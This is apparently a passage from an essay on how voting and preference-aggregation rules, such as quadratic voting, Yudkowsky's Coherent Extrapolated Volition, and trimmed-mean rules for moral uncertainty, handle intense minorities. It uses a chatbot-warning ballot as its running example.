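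The majority can defend itself by moving a few credits to the contested question, if it knows what the fanatics plan to do. Suppose 20% of users are fanatics. In every hundred users, the fanatics cast 200 votes and the other eighty cast 160. The eighty win if each casts slightly more than 2.5 votes on that question, which takes just over 6.25 credits instead of four. Their votes on each of the other questions fall only from 2 to about 1.98. Voters who have heard that the contest is close have a reason to shift their credits, but a quiet campaign might succeed before most of them notice it.

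Several single-issue groups are harder to outvote than one. A lone group of 10% loses by 180 votes to 100. But suppose there are six such groups, each with a different issue, and none of them spends anything on the other groups' issues. The remaining 40% of users then cast only 80 votes on each of the six questions, so every group wins by 100 votes to 80 without having to agree on a trade, even though 90% of users disagree with it.

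### Would the rule make people more extreme?

These calculations take people's preferences as fixed. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, worries that quadratic voting would change them. Advocates of the rule like to use same-sex marriage as their example. Cowen supports same-sex marriage, but he asks whether the rule's inventors would ever have opened with the anti-abortion movement instead, and says that, like David Hume, he is more afraid of intense minorities than not. He argues that if such groups know they can buy their way to power, they will find it easier to recruit members and raise money, and he fears this would "fray democracy" over time.

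Cowen would rather have politics reward persuasion, because a group that has to persuade others has a reason to seek the centre. He thinks Nordic democracies owe some of their success to subtle social habits that discourage extremism. He admits that American extremism has produced good ideas as well as bad ones, and that persuasion works poorly where people vote along ethnic lines.

Posner, in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, replies that majority rule drives minorities to disruption. People who always lose turn to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience because they can get attention only by making life miserable for the majority. Quadratic voting would give these minorities a peaceful way to win and would partly compensate the people they defeat. Minorities would still try to persuade others, since buying votes gets expensive quickly. In response to the claim that quadratic voting would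 turn moderates into extremists, Posner says there are no good theories of how preferences change. He thinks that people who keep losing are as likely to give up on the political system as to give up their views.

The point about disruption is good, but two parts of this reply depend on voters paying with money. Voice credits compensate nobody, and a single-issue voter gives up little by spending them all on one question. The 25-question ballot also suggests that Cowen is right about the incentives. A campaigner gains four votes by turning an opponent into an ordinary supporter, because two votes against become two in favour, but gains eight by persuading an ordinary supporter to care about nothing else. Under one person, one vote, converting the opponent would gain two votes and radicalising the supporter would gain none. Under quadratic voting with credits, radicalising a supporter gains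 more votes than converting an opponent whenever the ballot has more than nine questions.

It is unclear whether campaigners would respond to this incentive. Getting someone to abandon every other political concern may be much harder than changing their mind about one question, and the trials of quadratic voting described earlier weren't designed to test whether voters become more extreme. A developer who repeated such a vote every year could check whether the share of single-issue ballots was growing.

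### Making it easier to block than to act

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered minorities with strong convictions. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agree, or "cohere".

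Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A wish counts for more when people hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It counts for less when it is "muddled", meaning self-contradictory, like the wish of someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

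He also wanted it to take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

This asymmetry protects a minority that only wants other people to leave it alone. If 60% of humanity mildly favoured closing a small religion, its members could stop them without winning anyone over. But it also empowers people who object to what others do with their own lives. A determined minority that considered life-extending medicine wicked might be able to keep it from everyone else. Testing for muddle offers limited protection, because a fanatic with one overriding principle may contradict himself less than a moderate trying to respect several. More knowledge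 would change some fanatics' minds, but others might know all the facts and still hold the same values.

Who gets to block also depends on what counts as acting. Slaveholders can block abolition if slavery is treated as the existing state of affairs, but enslaved people can block slavery if it is treated as something slaveholders do to them. Among the hundred users, the forty have the advantage if the chatbot already gives the warning and the question is whether to remove it, while a user who dislikes warnings has the advantage if the question is whether to add one.

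Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky demoted them to a guess about the kind of society people might choose to live in, and he left the change of mind in the published text. He had come to think that building in a requirement for compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

In his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he still holds that strength should count. He argues that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, because most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals. He borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates bargain in an imaginary parliament and can each spend much of their limited influence on one decision, much like voters with credits.

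This parliament turned out to have a serious flaw. The delegates bargain as if the AI would settle any disagreement by picking one of them at random to decide everything. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts that a few sincere sadists could exploit this. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, that hell is worth −100 to each victim, and that the future the other 99% want is worth +1. Without a deal, each of the 99% can expect

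$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

Sadists with 1% of the votes could take the whole future. For the other voters, hell would be worse than getting nothing, so they would do better to give the sadists every resource in return for a promise not to create it.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) points out the flaw by imagining a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates agree to a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one in an imaginary lottery. The fanatics' power comes from how badly they could hurt others, so a rule that ignored how strongly they felt wouldn't stop them. Cederborg argues that dropping the lottery wouldn't be enough either, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to the rest.

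### Limits on anyone's influence

One response is to limit how far extreme scores can affect the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) studies such limits for an AI system that is unsure which moral theory is right. The system divides its confidence among the theories, and each theory's share is like a group's share of the electorate in a vote.

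In one example, a firefighting robot can either save a person it sees in one room or break into a second room, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. The robot has 99% confidence in a theory that scores the second room −1 and the first −2. It has 1% confidence in a theory that scores the second room −10,000 and the first −1,000. Adding the weighted scores gives −100.99 for the second room and −11.98 for the first, so the robot chooses the first room, as recommended by the theory in which it has only 1% confidence.

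Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories *dominant* if the final ranking matches the one the group would have produced alone and differs from the one the remaining theories would have produced. A rule is *$k$-fanatical* if, whatever the options and whatever the existing theories imply, adding some group with a total share of at most $k$ could make that group dominant. This excludes harmless tie-breaking, since a theory with a 1% share may decide between two equally matched rivals but couldn't prevail against every possible opposition.

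Adding up scores is provably fanatical for every share $k$, however small. So is choosing the option whose lowest score is highest, because one very pessimistic theory can decide everything. Taking the median score is never fanatical for a share below one half. The *trimmed mean* falls between these rules. It sets aside the highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed share at each end, and averages the rest. This prevents a group from dictating the result if its share is no larger than the trimmed share, but not if it is larger.

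Strength of conviction can still affect the result after the most extreme scores are dropped. Suppose each of the hundred users gives 0 to the answer they like less. If the developer drops the ten highest and ten lowest scores for each answer, B still wins, by 90 to 50. B keeps winning until the developer drops thirty scores from each end, when the two answers tie. A has the higher median score, so using the median gives the same result as majority rule.

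Trimming extreme scores hurts small groups with a lot to lose. Posner and Weyl estimate that 4% of Californians were LGBT. If all of them had given the ban on same-sex marriage the lowest scores and its rejection the highest, a rule that trimmed 5% of scores from each end would have dropped all of theirs. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that a rule less sensitive to fanatics is also less sensitive to what is at stake, and they suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise.

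Normalisation restrains the utility monster but not the single-issue group, so the developer might also limit each person to four votes on any of the 25 questions. Fanatics would then need a third of the electorate to win, instead of a sixth, but so would a group that has one urgent need and little interest in anything else. With a limit of two votes, every question would go back to majority rule.

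### Taking some questions off the ballot

A developer could instead decide that nobody may vote on certain matters, however strongly they feel. Constitutions do this with basic rights. Some such protection is clearly needed because, as Posner and Weyl point out, an unrestricted majority can take a minority's property, jail its members and deny them the vote.

Still, Posner and Weyl claim that the usual remedies, supermajority rules and rights protected by judges, "badly misfire", for example by causing gridlock or corruption. In a separate blog post, Posner says that judicially enforced rights are meant to correct the defects of majority rule but do so very badly. He and Weyl would partly replace these remedies with quadratic voting.

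Weighting by conviction can't fully replace rights. On the 25-question ballot, a persecuted group making up 1% of users can cast only 10 votes for every 198 against it. A right protects that group, and would protect even a single person. Posner himself notes that nearly everyone has intense preferences about something, which helps explain why majorities support protecting minorities. People who don't know when they will be outvoted have a reason to agree beforehand on some limits on what a majority can do.

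Deciding what goes on the list is difficult. Yudkowsky considered that 80% of humanity might be selfish even after his improvements. They might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this wouldn't harm the voters. A correspondent was uncomfortable that the design allowed this. Yudkowsky answered that writing in a bill of rights would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

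That is a reason for humility in someone designing the permanent government of humanity. A mistaken right does much less harm in a chatbot, because the developer can correct it next month. But a list of rights also attracts fanatics, because a group that gets its demand onto the list never has to win another vote. A user who believes a chatbot must never mock his religion and a user who believes nobody may censor satire would both call their demands rights. Even the dispute over the warning could become a contest between a right to safety information and a right to an answer without a lecture.

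### Leaving some preferences out

Most people who fear fanatics are thinking of people who want to control or hurt others. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that preferences about what other people should have or do, which he called *external*, shouldn't count in a utilitarian sum. Harsanyi defended adding up utilities but wanted to leave out malicious preferences such as sadism and envy.

Cederborg's proposal falls between the two. The AI would ignore a preference about a person unless the preference reflects concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would then not count, so the heretics' delegates would have nothing to fear.

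These filters give different results:

| Preference | Dworkin: leave out external preferences | Harsanyi: leave out malicious preferences | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants the warning for her own recovery | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| The retired nurse wants strangers to see the warning | Left out | Counts | Counts |
| An activist wants people to stop hurting animals | Left out | Counts | Probably counts |
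| A believer wants heretics to suffer because they deserve it | Left out | Unclear, since he calls it justice | Left out |
| A believer wants to force heretics to convert, to save their souls | Left out | Counts | Depends on what "concern" means |

Dworkin's filter is the easiest to apply, but it excludes supportive preferences about other people as well as hostile ones. Heterosexual supporters of same-sex marriage would lose their say on it. Animals can't vote, so their only protection in Yudkowsky's scheme is that some humans care strongly about them, and this filter would remove that protection. People can also rephrase an external preference as a personal one. For example, someone who wants a religion banned can say he wants to live in a town where everyone shares his faith.

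Leaving out only malicious preferences keeps the nurse and the animals' defenders, but it requires knowing people's motives. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, though his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to stop hating, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred would want on reflection. This approach is attractive because it uses Fred's own standards against his hatred, but it wouldn't work on someone who was proud of hating. A developer with a set of ratings also can't look inside people's minds to learn their motives.

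Cederborg's rule avoids most of these problems, but it depends on how "concern" is interpreted. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that torture will save a heretic's soul would say he is deeply concerned for the heretic's well-being. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of the rule would exclude the inquisitor. That is probably true, but excluding him requires rejecting his view of what is good for people.

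Arbital describes a fallback with a similar filter, for use if the AI's builders found the result of everyone's wishes too horrible to allow. The AI would then start again without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. Yudkowsky defends this by arguing that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. The filter still wouldn't exclude the inquisitor, because he does care about others in his own way.

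### Two minorities with the same ballot

Suppose a fifth of users belong to a minority religion and want the chatbot to stop calling their religion a dangerous cult. In another country, a fifth of users want the chatbot to start saying this about somebody else's religion. Both groups spend all their credits on this question, both would refuse any trade, and both win by 200 votes to 160. If the developer limits each user to four votes per question, both lose by 160 to 80.

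No rule that uses only the strength of these reports can help the first group without helping the second. Making it easier to block a change than to make one would separate the groups only by chance, depending on what each chatbot already said. To tell them apart, the developer has to ask what each group would lose. Members of the first may lose jobs or friends because of what the chatbot says about them, while members of the second would mostly lose the satisfaction of seeing other people condemned. Scanlon's distinction between urgent claims and strong preferences supports the first group, as does weighting by stakes, but both require a view about which interests matter.

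The second group may reply that the religion abuses children and that it is trying to protect those children. The developer can investigate that claim, and if it is true, the children's interests may outweigh the believers' wish for a better reputation. If it is false, the second group's certainty gives the developer no reason to repeat it.
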